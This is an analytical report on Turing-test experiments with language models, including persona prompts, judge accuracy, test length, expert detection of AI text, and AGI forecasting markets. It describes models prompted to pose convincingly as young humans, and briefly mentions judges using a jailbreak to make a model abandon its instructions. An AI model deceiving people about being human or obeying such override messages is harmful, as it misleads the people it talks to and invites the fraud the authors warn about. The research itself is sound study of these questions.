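Judges made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games, for instance about the other party's job or day. In half of the games they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Most judges did nothing like the examination on a sonnet that Turing imagined. GPT-4o classified the games, each of which could fall into several categories. Earlier studies had already indicated that it agreed with human raters about as well as they agreed with one another.

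The most accurate judges typed nonsense to see how the other party would react, or tried a *jailbreak*, a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions, such as an order to ignore everything it had been told. These tactics were rare. Questions about the weather or human experience were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen point out that language models are trained on a great deal of text about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so they can answer such questions well.

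That finding reverses their 2024 result. In the two-party test, judges were right 75% of the time when they asked about human experiences and 78% when they asked about logic or mathematics. The models, format and participants all changed in between, so it isn't clear which change made experience a worse subject. Even so, a list of good questions may go out of date quickly.

Jannai and colleagues found that typing errors, a popular clue, misled players. Many people assumed that only humans make them, but the designers had told some bots to do so. In about 26,000 conversations that mentioned spelling, players identified the bots less than 55% of the time, compared with 60% overall. Players did better when they asked about geopolitical conflicts, answering correctly 68% of the time. The designers suspected that they hadn't given the bots enough current information on these conflicts, a gap they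 could fix in the next version.

These figures are all correlations, and judges who choose unusual questions may also be better at reading the answers. In 2024, judges who accused the hidden party of being an AI were right 80% of the time, but many had presumably noticed something suspicious first. To find out whether jailbreaks work, researchers would need to tell randomly chosen judges to use them. Jones and Bergen propose training judges this way but have not tried it.

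Judges explained their verdicts mainly by the hidden party's language (27% of reasons) or by how the conversation flowed (23%). Some cited only a feeling. Reasons based on how directly a party answered questions, or on gaps in its knowledge, were more reliable. One judge picked as the human the party that didn't know something "that any AI should know". This supports the point about Mitsuku and the population of Norway, that too much knowledge can give a machine away.

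### Does knowing about AI help?

Judges who say they know more about language models have not consistently been more accurate. Jones and Bergen found in 2023 that they were, though most of the difference was between people who claimed no knowledge and people who claimed at least some. In the 2024 study, self-reported knowledge made no difference. In the three-party studies, neither self-reported knowledge nor frequent use of chatbots significantly predicted accuracy in any group.

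The evidence that practice helps is slightly better. Judges in the 2023 study improved as they played more games, and so did the online judges in the five-minute three-party study. The undergraduates did not improve significantly. None of the three-party judges found out after a round whether they had been right, so they had little to learn from.

The preprint stresses that even people who do research with language models were no better than other participants at identifying the model. This is limited evidence about experts, because participants rated their own knowledge, and someone may know how to train a model without ever having tried to tell one from a person. Jones and Bergen did not select participants for expertise, and in the PNAS article they suggest recruiting specialists in AI or psychology to find out whether anyone can reliably tell the difference.

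### How much credit the persona prompt deserves

The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73%. Without it, neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o was significantly more convincing than ELIZA in either group. In the 2023 study, a slight edit that made GPT-4's character less informal coincided with a rise in its win rate from 39% to 50%, though similar edits to other prompts had no such effect.

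This invites the objection that the prompt's author, rather than the model, passed the test. In the preprint *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen call this "a distinction without a difference". They argue that people also had to write ELIZA's rules, and that developers could train a model to behave this way without a prompt. The 2026 article repeats both arguments and adds that an uninstructed model would fail trivially, by admitting to being an AI.

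Jones and Bergen concede more in the article than they did in the preprint, however. The basic prompt described the test and its goal, but the models still could not work out how to act. This is a limitation, because a person who had to pass as a member of another group would at least try to think about how its members talk. Jones and Bergen also admit that they don't know how far the results depend on this particular prompt.

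Slang and brevity may also be mere tricks. Kurzweil made a similar complaint about Eugene Goostman, whose age and poor English excused its mistakes. The new character has no such excuse for bad English, but an introvert can give short answers without seeming evasive, and short answers contain fewer mistakes. A judge who reads only about four answers might not find their brevity suspicious.

Jones and Bergen reply that a machine cannot win a three-party test by tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than a real person in the same game. In the preprint, they wrote that it had to beat each person it is compared with. In the published version, they corrected this to half of them, which matches a 50% win rate.

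This reply is only partly convincing. A trick can be enough if judges pay most attention to style and the confederates don't use the trick themselves. The confederates were told to convince the judge, but they got no advice on how and no bonus for success. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. If that is right, part of the machine's advantage was better coaching. An experiment that gave confederates the same advice, or paid them for each judge they convinced, could measure how large that part was.

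### What Jones and Bergen think a pass shows

Jones and Bergen explain that a machine can seem more human than a real person because judges compare both with their own ideas of how people and AIs talk. The machine can match a judge's idea of a person more closely, or differ more from the judge's idea of an AI. These ideas change as people use new chatbots, so an unaltered model might score differently a few years later.

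A win rate of 73% also means that GPT-4.5 was, in one sense, distinguishable from people. If a machine were indistinguishable, no method of choosing could beat 50%. But someone who knew these results could find the real person in 73% of games by picking whichever party seemed *less* human to the average judge. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that one might call this a failure, but they answer that people also differ in how human they seem. If two people competed, the more charming one might win most of the time, and nobody would conclude that this person was not human.

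This answer works if the test measures whether a machine can pass for a person, but it does not support the claim that people and GPT-4.5 are indistinguishable. It is accurate to say that judges could not reliably identify GPT-4.5 as the machine. That is enough for most practical uses of the result, because a person who receives a message from a stranger online has no win rates to check.

Jones and Bergen state flatly in the preprint that the test measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence, but in the article they present this as one interpretation. They suggest that judges seldom tested knowledge or reasoning because people no longer expect a machine to fail at arithmetic or chess. Most of the judges never tested a machine's reasoning, so its success shows little about that ability.

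In their view, the results show that a language model can take the place of a person in a short conversation without the other person noticing. They worry about fraud and manipulation, and about companies that could influence people through simulated friends. They limit the claim to lay judges and short interactions, and leave higher stakes, longer sessions and practice with feedback to later experiments.

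### Tests since the PNAS article, and other formats

GPT-5 seems to be the newest model tested in a large live experiment of this kind. Other experiments in 2026 were smaller or changed the task.

*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a test in Finnish. The researchers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. In 36 games, judges gave 17 correct verdicts and 16 incorrect ones, and were undecided in 3. The language model passed by the criterion the researchers had registered in advance, which was again that judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. Of the 33 verdicts, 52% were correct, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 67%. The result makes it less likely that models can pass only in English, but the sample is too small to show that Finnish judges do no better than chance.

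These judges also gave provisional verdicts during the conversations, about five per game. Of all 178 verdicts, including the final ones, 24% were undecided. Only 8% of the final verdicts were undecided, and the rest were still split almost evenly between correct and incorrect. Further conversation seems to have made judges more willing to decide without making them clearly better at the task.

*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes a group version of the Turing test without a separate judge. Seventeen people and 19 language models talked in mixed groups, and each participant, human or machine, judged the others. The models sometimes passed as human, but participants could still recognise people by some signs. Because so few people took part, the experiment is better evidence that such a test is workable than of how well current models would do in it.

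Machines did much worse in speech than in text. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that listen and answer aloud. Human judges correctly classified about 84% of the dialogues between a person and a machine, but misclassified about 30% of those between two people. The judges were therefore somewhat too ready to suspect a machine, which inflates the 84% figure. Even so, the machines fell far short of the win rates in the typed tests, so a model that passes in text may still be easy to recognise when it speaks.

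In some studies described as Turing tests, the judges ask no questions. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), people and AI models read transcripts of conversations that someone else had held. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) had 1,920 people each give one verdict after comparing answers written by humans and by GPT-5. Judges in such studies cannot follow up on a suspicious answer, so a machine's success is weaker evidence of how it would fare against a judge who can.

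Two models newer than GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, have served as judges in this kind of research. In *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), each model read pairs of dialogues and tried to pick the one between two humans. Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 78% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 76%, compared with 50% for guessing. The machines' messages must therefore have differed from human ones in ways that a careful enough reader could detect.

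## Whether longer questioning and expert judges expose the models

Experiments so far do not settle whether two hours of live questioning by experts would expose the machine, even if AI systems can pick it out from transcripts of five-minute conversations. Some machines become less convincing as a conversation goes on, but judges with more time have not consistently been more accurate. A few people detect AI writing very reliably, but they have shown this on finished articles, not in conversation.

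### Why two hours should be harder

The LessWrong post *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* says the main difficulty for a program is that a judge who finds a weak point can spend the rest of the conversation on it. It also reports, from first-hand experience, that two minutes of unpractised questioning was typically enough to catch the bots on the Human or Not website. Most players did worse, identifying only 60% of the bots.

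A longer test also gives the machine more chances to make a decisive mistake. Suppose, as a toy example, that each question has a 2% chance of drawing an answer that no person would give. Judges in Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games asked each party about 11 questions, so they would expose the machine in about 20% of games (1 − 0.98¹¹). At the same pace, judges could ask 88 questions in two hours and would expose it in about 83% of games. An expert who knew where models fail could raise the 2% chance per question.

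The machine also has to keep more of its claims consistent. If it says early on that it is a student who is bad at maths, it must not spot an error in a sum an hour later. Software can slow its messages to human typing speed, but a judge with two hours can set a task that takes a person ten minutes, such as comparing two long recipes. The machine then has to wait about ten minutes before answering and miss roughly what a person would miss.

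A contradiction may be weak evidence that a judge is talking to a model, because people also forget things and contradict themselves. The Finnish test, *Cultural Competence in Context*, used a persona prompt written by a language model. The prompt allowed the imitator to forget details, answer evasively and shift its views slightly during the conversation.

### Why more time may not help

Judges can also be wrong about what a clue means. Half of the Finnish judges began by looking at how the two parties wrote, which was the least accurate of the five kinds of clue they used. Judges cited colloquial Finnish in 23 rounds, always as a sign of a human. They were right in two of those rounds, wrong in 15 and undecided in six. In earlier studies, where people imitated members of another social group, judges had found language the most reliable clue. Language misled the Finnish judges because ChatGPT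 5.2 could write colloquial Finnish and they didn't expect it to.

A longer conversation would not have corrected this mistake, because judges learn which participant was human only after the verdict, if at all. A judge who takes slang as a sign of a human will become more confident with each slangy message.

A second toy calculation shows how much depends on whether clues mislead. Suppose that each answer gives the judge one clue, that the clues are independent, and that the judge goes with the majority. If each clue points the right way with probability *p*, the chance that most of *n* clues do (for odd *n*) is the sum of

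C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

over every *k* greater than *n*/2, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* clues out of *n*.

| Each clue points the right way | Majority of 9 clues is right | Majority of 101 clues is right |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the time | 62% | 84% |
| 45% of the time | 38% | 16% |

At one clue per answer and the pace of the 15-minute games, nine clues would take about 12 minutes and 101 would take well over two hours. The extra time makes slightly perceptive judges much more accurate and slightly mistaken judges much less accurate. If a panel had equal numbers of both, its average accuracy would be 50% at either length. An experiment could therefore find no average effect of length even though length greatly changed every judge's accuracy. A long test is therefore most useful with judges who already read the clues correctly.

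However, real clues are not independent. A single persona prompt produces the slang, the short answers and the typing errors, so a judge who notices all three learns little more than a judge who notices one. The judge also interprets all the clues using the same beliefs about machines. If 99 clues came from nine habits that each appeared 11 times, they would provide no more evidence than nine clues, and the perceptive judge would be right 62% of the time instead of 84%.

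Judges can weigh clues instead of counting them. One impossible answer can outweigh fifty plausible ones, as in the first toy example. Judges can also check a doubtful clue, for instance by asking both parties to write formally for a while and seeing how much of the difference remains. Such checks take time, which favors longer tests, but only if judges think to make them.

### Experiments that varied the length

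*X-TURING* (Wu, Wu and Zhao, 2024) gives the clearest sign that long conversations make a machine easier to detect. The researchers gave three models the chat history of a real person to imitate. Then 236 volunteers read pairs of conversations, one between two humans and one between a human and a model, and tried to tell which was which. The table shows how often they were wrong. A turn is one or more messages from one side and the other side's reply.

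| Model | 3 turns | 10 turns | 110 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 52% | 39% | 13% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 52% | 32% | 7% |
| Qwen-110B | 45% | 23% | 1% |

In the 110-turn condition, the model wrote the first 100 turns itself, playing both sides, and a person then talked to it for ten more. The judges evaluated only those last ten turns, the same number as in the 10-turn condition. The drop from 39% to 13% must therefore reflect a change in how GPT-4 wrote. All three models' messages had become longer, and by the end Qwen's were wordy and full of odd emoji.

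This is a real weakness, but the design probably exaggerates it. A model that reads 100 turns of its own imitation may copy its own errors, whereas in a live test the judge keeps adding human text. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may hold a style for longer.

In *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025), judges at a New Zealand university used two laptops to question GPT-4-Turbo and a person, with no time limit. They identified the machine in 36 of 37 games, which lasted 14 minutes on average. The researchers suggest that short time limits may explain why models passed in other studies.

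Their own data give that explanation little support. Longer games were not significantly more accurate, and the judges were right in the few that ended within five minutes. Jones and Bergen's 15-minute replication gave judges about as much time, yet GPT-5 and LLaMa won more than half of their games, while GPT-4-Turbo won one in 37 in Temtsin and colleagues' study. The difference must come mostly from something else, most likely the model and its prompt. Jones and Bergen's persona used slang, but Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to answer in formal language. They also told it to pause before answering, which a language model cannot do by itself. Unless their software added a delay, the speed of its replies may have revealed that it was a machine.

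The same researchers ran Turing's original game, in which a man imitates a woman. Those games took longer, 24 minutes on average, and judges were right in only 16 of 37. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two games' scores.) Judges who can stop when they like probably take longer when the decision is hard, so comparing their short and long games is weak evidence of how extra time would affect a given judge.

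A test's length is also a poor measure of how much questioning takes place. The Finnish games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, longer than a single round of a Loebner final, but the typical judge asked only five questions, about as many as in a five-minute game. Each participant had to judge and answer at the same time, and nobody hurried them. Temtsin and colleagues mention a related danger, that a machine can use up a fixed time limit with long answers. An organiser who wants a two-hour test to include enough questioning would do well to set a minimum number of questions too.

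### Length in recorded conversations

Several studies have asked people or programs to judge conversations that someone else held. In *The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025), 203 people read pairs of Reddit discussions on the same topic, one real and the other written by GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B. They picked the real one 61% of the time. The researchers had predicted that longer discussions would be easier to judge, but found no significant effect of length (*p* = 0.36). Accuracy was highest with eight comments and close to chance with 16. The researchers suggest that readers may have tired of the long threads, which is plausible, since each person judged several pairs and could only read them.

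*Inverse Turing Bench*, which uses 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, found no clear trend either. The accuracy of its AI judges rose and fell as the number of turns increased. This is weak evidence, because the longest conversations were rare and may have involved different models and prompts. In the spoken conversations of *Human or Machine?*, accuracy showed no significant trend with length. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022) found that machines fooled judges slightly less often as conversations grew longer, but it tested older models, including a version of GPT-3.

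These studies provide little evidence about a two-hour test. Five minutes of typing and 16 Reddit comments are both short, and someone who is only reading comments can't follow up on a suspicion. The studies do count against the idea that more text automatically makes a machine easier to spot.

### Whether there is anything for an expert to find

No amount of expertise would help a judge identify a machine whose messages were statistically the same as a person's. *Beyond pass or fail* tested for statistical differences in written answers to questions about short stories, such as why a character had told a lie. A simple statistical model using 12 features, including length, punctuation and typing errors, distinguished GPT-4's answers from human ones 98% of the time and GPT-5's 93% of the time. Nobody had told either model to imitate a person, so these figures are probably higher than they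 would be in a Turing test.

People used much less of this information. The study measured how well judges told the two sources apart, on a scale where guessing scores 0. With GPT-5's answers, people scored 0.77 when asked to find the machine's answer and 0.27 when asked to find the human's. GPT-5, acting as a judge, scored about 2 on both tasks. The human judges still treated length as a clue, although GPT-5's answers, unlike GPT-4's, were not noticeably longer than people's. Judges who often used chatbots relied more on punctuation and typing errors when looking for the machine's answer. They were more accurate than other judges at finding it, but not at finding the human's.

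*Inverse Turing Bench* suggests that conversations also contain useful clues. GPTZero, a commercial program that looks for statistical patterns typical of language models, identified the human conversation in 89% of pairs, while the judges who had asked the questions were right in 55% of the same games. But the persona prompt hid many clues from judges who read for meaning, as the following accuracies show.

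| Judge | Machine without persona | Machine with persona |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 58% |
| Original human judges | 69% | 40% |

GPTZero did about equally well with and without the persona. A human expert cannot calculate how probable each word is, and might do no better than Claude. The two AI judges are newer than the models they were judging and may have seen similar text in training, so their scores without a persona may overstate their ability.

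### People who detect AI text reliably

The best evidence that expertise matters comes from Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*. They hired nine people to read non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words and judge whether a person or an AI had written each one. Four of the nine rarely or never used language models for writing. These four labeled 57% of the AI articles as AI-written, but also 52% of the human ones, so they could hardly tell the difference, though they were confident in their judgments. The other five regularly used language models to write or edit. On the same 60 articles, they identified 93% of the AI texts and mislabeled about 4% of the human ones.

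These five then judged another 240 articles, some of them written by a model they hadn't encountered before or by one instructed to sound human. Their majority vote was wrong on only one of the 300 articles in total. They had received no training or feedback. They looked for words that language models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", and for formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings.

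An expert who does very well with one model may still fail with the next. One of the five readers, who did far better with other models, caught only five of the 30 ordinary articles by OpenAI's o1-pro and none of the 30 it wrote with instructions to sound human. Russell and colleagues attribute this to the reader relying too much on informality as a sign of a human author. The Finnish judges made the same mistake with colloquial language, and prompting a model to adopt a slangy persona makes it more likely.

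Training seems to help a little. The survey *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024) cites a study in which teachers of English as a second language identified AI-written essays with 61% accuracy, and 67% after brief practice on their own. The survey also cites an experiment with pairs of answers in which experts familiar with ChatGPT did much better than amateurs. Readers with experience of AI were also more accurate in *X-TURING*.

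These results are hard to reconcile with Jones and Bergen's live tests, where people who said they knew more about language models were no better at spotting them. The kind of experience may explain the difference, since Russell and colleagues' best readers regularly worked with AI prose. If so, an organiser who chose judges by their academic knowledge of AI could miss the best judges.

*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* can't show whether expertise helps judges, although 13 of its 17 human participants worked or studied in computing. Those 13 scored 73%, but the other four are too few for a comparison. It is also unclear whether 73% is the share of participants labelled correctly, where guessing would score 50%, or the share of rooms labelled entirely correctly, where guessing would score 12.5%. The machines were small models, and in the three-minute chats their messages were over three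 times as long as people's, which made them easy to spot.

Judges may benefit from knowledge of a subject as well as knowledge of AI. *Cultural Competence in Context* describes an earlier Turing test among rock climbers. The model got the slang and facts of the sport right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. General questions about human experience were among the least useful in Jones and Bergen's games, but models may have less to draw on when asked about the experiences of a small group, and a judge from that group would notice unconvincing answers.

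### How far reading resembles questioning

An article gives a reader several hundred words of continuous prose with an opening, a structure and an ending, while a judge in a five-minute game sees about four short replies, which have no room for a formulaic conclusion. In a two-hour game, a machine that gave 88 answers of ten words each would produce 880 words, about as much as a long article in Russell and colleagues' experiment. But it would be casual chat written in character and would lack many of the clues those readers relied on.

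Live questioning also has advantages over reading transcripts. A judge can ask for the kind of text that models write badly, or ask for a 300-word story and look for phrases that models often use. In a three-party test, the judge can compare the result with a real person's. But the machine can react to the judge's suspicions, and the judge has to think of and type questions while reading. The original judges in *Inverse Turing Bench* did worse than several AI systems that only read their conversations, though a fair test of whether having to ask questions makes judges less accurate would give the transcripts to other people.

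The expert readers' success therefore makes it likely that some people would be much better judges than the volunteers in most Turing tests, but it does not show how much better. No published experiment seems to have had judges with a proven ability to detect AI question a recent language model for an hour or more. Of the closest experiments, the Finnish games were long enough but had few questions and lay judges, the one by Temtsin and colleagues excluded people with a background in computer science, and the one with expert readers involved no questioning.

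### The missing experiment

The missing experiment would compare expert and lay judges in games of 15 minutes and two hours. Organisers could begin with the selection stage proposed in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind*, but choose judges who have shown that they can tell machines from people in live chats instead of articles. They would then randomly assign these judges and a group of lay judges to three-party games of either length. Every game would use the same current model with the same persona prompt, and the confederates would get equally good advice on how to seem human. Other experts could read the transcripts afterwards, which would show how much the questioning itself contributed.

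The better the expert judges are at identifying the machine, the fewer games such an experiment needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the machine's win rate from 50% to 35%, each of the two groups being compared would need about 170 games. If each long game takes two hours for both a judge and a confederate, one group of long games would take 680 hours of people's time. If expert judges could push the win rate down to 20%, about 40 games per group would be enough, and one group of long games would take 160 hours.

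## The experiments checked against each question's requirements

Until someone runs that experiment, the closest evidence comes from Jones and Bergen's five-minute and 15-minute games. The table compares them with the four tests. Each mark applies to both game lengths unless otherwise noted. The marks for the pass rule concern GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 with the persona prompt. "Unclear" means that the rules or the published results don't settle the point.

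| Test | Length | Media | Judges | Confederates | Pass rule | Organiser | Who accepts the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loebner silver standard | 25 minutes per pair. **Missed** at five minutes, **unclear** at 15 | Typed text. **Met** | Reasonably well informed. **Missed** | One per game. **Met** | Half the judges, "reliably". **Met** on most readings | Anyone. **Met** | Metaculus, or the author and two experts in a dispute. **Unclear** |
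| Two-hour multimedia test | Two hours. **Missed** | Text, images and audio. **Missed** | Told to ask hard questions and unmask the machine. **Unclear** | Number not stated. **Met** | None stated. **Met** on the likely rules | Anyone. **Met** | Metaculus's administrators. **Unclear** |
| Long, informed, adversarial test | Two hours in a row. **Missed** | Any. **Met** | AI experts. **Missed** | AI experts trying to prove they are human. **Missed** | Half the judges rate the AI above 20% of confederates. **Met** | Anyone. **Met** | Metaculus's administrators. **Missed** as of October 2025 |
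| Kurzweil–Kapor bet | Two hours per judge and candidate. **Missed** | Typed text. **Met** | Three, chosen by the committee. **Missed** | Three, all interviewed by every judge. **Missed** | Two of three judges say "human", plus a median rank. **Unclear** | The committee. **Missed** | Long Now. **Missed** |

### High scores from the wrong judges

The machines do best on the numerical thresholds. GPT-4.5 won 73% of its five-minute games, and GPT-5 won 59% of its 15-minute games. With four independent judges of the same kind, GPT-4.5 would fool at least two about 94% of the time and GPT-5 about 81%, compared with 69% for an ordinary person in the machine's place. GPT-5's true win rate could plausibly be from 51% to 67%, so its chance of fooling at least two judges could be from 70% to 89%. Both machines also satisfy Barnett's 20% rule, which amounts to a win rate of 50% when each judge meets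 one confederate.

The bet's pass rule is harder to apply, because its judges label and rank four candidates, while Jones and Bergen's judges chose between two. If each choice of the machine counted as a "human" label, GPT-4.5 would get that label from at least two of three judges 82% of the time, and GPT-5 63% of the time. These figures cover only the verdict condition. The games can't be used to check the ranking condition, because each judge compared the machine with only one person.

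All these percentages apply only to judges like those who took part, not to experts. If experts cut GPT-5's win rate from 59% to 35%, its chance of fooling at least two of four judges would fall from 81% to 44%. Nobody has measured the win rate with expert judges.

An expert judge might lower GPT-4.5's score without being able to detect it. A trader on Manifold who had played the game online argued that judges should never pick the machine as the human more than half the time, because they could always choose at random. The lay judges didn't know that their instincts were misleading them. A judge who had read Jones and Bergen's results might suspect this and flip a coin. If all four judges on a panel did so, GPT-4.5's chance of passing would fall from 94% to 69%.

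The experiments don't meet the requirements for length and judge expertise because Jones and Bergen were mainly studying whether ordinary people notice when a machine takes a person's place in a short conversation. Lay judges suit that purpose, and short games make it practical to run hundreds of them. Only the bet requires a particular organiser. Its own committee must decide the outcome, so an independent experiment can't settle it, however good the experiment is.

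### Could 15 minutes count as a Loebner test?

The experiments come closest to meeting the requirements of the weak AGI question, which requires only a test "of the type" that would win the silver medal. The 15-minute games arguably qualify. As in the 2018 final, each judge typed to one person and one machine at the same time. Fifteen minutes is 60% of a 25-minute round, and Loebner judges rarely needed the full round. The contest also used five-minute rounds in 2008 and lay judges in 1991. In a traditional final, four judges questioned a program for 100 minutes in total, whereas GPT-5's 150 games lasted 37.5 hours. The additional questioning should carry some weight, because the question requires a machine to pass "reliably".

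The main argument against the experiments meeting the requirements is that Jones and Bergen did not select judges for their knowledge of AI, and the judges seldom tested knowledge or reasoning. The administrators' guidance is that judges should be reasonably well informed. They based it on past contests, in which judges had asked the chatbots Winograd schema questions, and not on these experiments.

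An informed judge can sometimes identify the machine quickly. One judge in the public version of the experiment, whose job was to automate business tasks with language models, began with "Hi, how many words are there in this sentence?" The machine answered eight and repeated it when asked if it was sure. The human correctly answered nine. Later models may not make that mistake, but few of the volunteers asked questions of this kind.

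On the administrators' reading, the 15-minute study doesn't qualify. Its games were also ten minutes too short, but that is a smaller problem. If 100 people who work with language models had judged the same games and GPT-5 had still won half of them, rejecting the result over length alone would be hard to justify.

Some observers already consider the clause met. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a Wharton business school professor who studies AI, posted in February 2026 that only the Atari game remained. He credited GPT-4.5 with the equivalent of the Loebner test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT. Even if he is right about each, these are three different models, and the question requires a single system to meet every criterion. OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4.5, so that model is unlikely to meet the remaining criteria.

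### Could it be "sufficiently similar" to a two-hour test?

The general AI question accepts a test "sufficiently similar" to its two-hour conversation with text, images and audio. It could be argued that the 15-minute games qualify, because LLaMa still won more than half of them and tripling the length did not clearly make either language model easier to detect. A further increase might make no difference either.

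But two hours is eight times as long as 15 minutes, and no experiment has shown that machines' win rates stay as high in games that long. The games also left out pictures and sound, and machines did much worse in the spoken test than in typed ones. The shorter length and the lack of pictures and sound both make the test easier for the machine. If the administrators accepted the 15-minute games, the "2-hour" requirement would seem to exclude nothing.

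An organiser could close most of this gap without recruiting experts, because the general AI question does not require them. A two-hour version of Jones and Bergen's experiment might well be enough if judges were told to ask difficult questions and could exchange photographs and voice messages with both parties. It would still not qualify for Barnett's later question, which requires expert judges.

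Neither Metaculus's staff nor Barnett seems to have said publicly whether the studies count. The best indirect evidence comes from Barnett's question about the long, informed, adversarial test, because it has no other requirements and resolves once someone publishes a credible report of a pass. Metaculus still listed it as open on 30 October 2025, seven months after the preprint, so the administrators evidently had not accepted the five-minute games. The weak and general AI questions also remained open, but their other requirements are enough to explain that.

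### How the AGI forecasts moved

The table gives median forecasts from saved copies of the Metaculus questions *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* and *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020). The first two rows predate the March 2025 preprint, and only the last row comes after the May 2026 publication in PNAS.

| Source and date of copy | Weak AGI question | General AI question |
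|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 21 December 2024 | 11 December 2026 | – |
| Metaculus, 22 February 2025 | – | 4 April 2030 |
| Metaculus, 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | – |
| Metaculus, 9 August 2025 | – | July 2032 |
| Metaculus, 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | – |
| Metaculus, 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Longterm Wiki, 15 March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| Metaculus, probably July 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

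The date of the last copy is uncertain, but it must be later than 15 May 2026 because the copy includes the outcome of a question about Italian gas storage on that date.

Both median dates moved later after the preprint. By July 2025 the weak AGI median was almost five months later than in December, and by August the general AI median was more than two years later than in February. In the last row, both medians are earlier again, the general AI median by 22 months compared with March 2026 and the weak AGI median by only six weeks compared with October 2025.

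None of these changes should be attributed to the Turing clause. Both questions require one system to meet every requirement, so the date depends on whichever requirement takes longest. Suppose a forecaster expected a system to pass the Turing test in 2026 and to explore all the rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* in 2028. If the preprint persuaded them to move the first date to 2025, their forecast for the whole question would still be 2028.

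Opposite changes can also cancel out. Suppose a forecaster raises the chance that a system meets the Turing clause by the end of 2027 from 60% to 90%, but lowers the chance that it meets the other requirements from 50% to 33%. If the two are independent, the chance that it meets all the requirements stays at about 30%. The forecast for the general AI question could therefore stay the same after good news about conversation if there was also bad news about robots that assemble model cars.

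Forecasters disagreed about which requirement would take longest. On 15 March 2025, traders in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* put the probability at 29%. One trader bet on "no" because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the need for a unified system. Another thought that only the Turing test and the unified system remained.

The number of forecasters on the general AI question also rose, from 1,499 in the February 2025 copy to 1,741 in the August copy, so newcomers could have moved the median even if nobody had changed their mind.

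### Forecasts that depend only on a Turing test

Questions with no other requirements are easier to interpret. Metaculus's median date for passing the long, informed, adversarial test was 11 April 2029 on 19 September 2025, and 10 May 2029 by 17 October. The forecast became 29 days later over 28 days, as if forecasters thought the test was always about three and a half years away. Another copy of the Metaculus question, apparently older but of uncertain date, gives 10 March 2029. These figures show no sign that the preprint brought the date closer, and they are too old to reflect the PNAS article.

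Forecasts on the Kurzweil–Kapor bet changed little on Metaculus but differed greatly between platforms. Metaculus's forecasters gave an AI about an 88% chance of passing when Manifold opened *AGI When?*, before the preprint, and 85% in both September and October 2025. On 13 July 2025, Manifold's traders gave Kurzweil a 60% chance of winning. On 24 November, Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version of the Turing* listed two markets on the same test, at 52% and 55%.

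The gap of about 30 percentage points is much larger than the gap between Manifold's own two markets. Perhaps Manifold's traders worried more about whether anyone would enter a suitable machine. If they agreed with Metaculus that a properly prepared machine had an 85% chance of passing, a price of 52% would imply only a 61% chance that somebody would enter one. But the sites' different users and incentives may also explain the gap. Traders may not want to tie up play money until 2029, and some people on Metaculus may have left old forecasts in place.

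The "expected" year on *AGI When?* is easy to misread because it is an average, and a small chance of a very late date has a large effect on it. Moving ten percentage points of probability from 2029 to 2049, for example, would raise it by two years. When it showed 2031 at one point, a trader noticed that the years 2025 to 2029 together had 62% of the probability, which put the median in 2029 or earlier. The expected year was 2031 on 8 April 2025, just after the preprint (Manifold), then 2034 on 18 May (Manifold) and 2036 on 7 March 2026. A copy of the market saved on 9 May 2026 showed 2046, but its comments end earlier than those in the March copy, so that figure may be out of date or wrong.

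Shortly before the preprint, one trader in Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* called the Metaculus and Long Bets versions of the adversarial Turing test useless for deciding when AGI had arrived. Another replied that anything less than true AGI was unlikely to pass a long, informed, adversarial test. Someone with the second view could accept every result from the short tests and still expect AGI to be years away.

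### A capable machine with no test to pass

A machine might become able to pass one of the demanding tests without anyone testing it. By March 2026, a trader on *AGI When?* had sold some shares for this reason, calling the market "fundamentally flawed". The trader thought that someone would have to organise a test and someone would have to build a leading model that would pose as a human. The trader expected developers to train their best models not to seem human, so the answer would come years late, once less scrupulous groups had caught up.

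Money is probably the smaller problem. A session of the Kurzweil–Kapor test with three trials takes 72 hours of the judges' time and 54 hours of the confederates' time. If everyone earned $150 an hour, their pay would total $18,900, slightly less than the stake. A test under Barnett's definition with four judges and five confederates would cost $13,200 at the same rate.

Finding the experts may be harder than paying them, because each judge in that test would spend 12 hours questioning six parties. Nobody has a strong reason to organise the test, either. Researchers can publish results from short tests with volunteers, and a company whose model passed would mainly be publicising the model's ability to deceive people.

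In the experiments so far, GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and LLaMa all posed as a young person when the prompt told them to, so ordinary commercial training did not prevent it. The worry about training is still plausible, because developers could tighten their rules, and a model that keeps up the pretence for 15 minutes might not do so for two hours.

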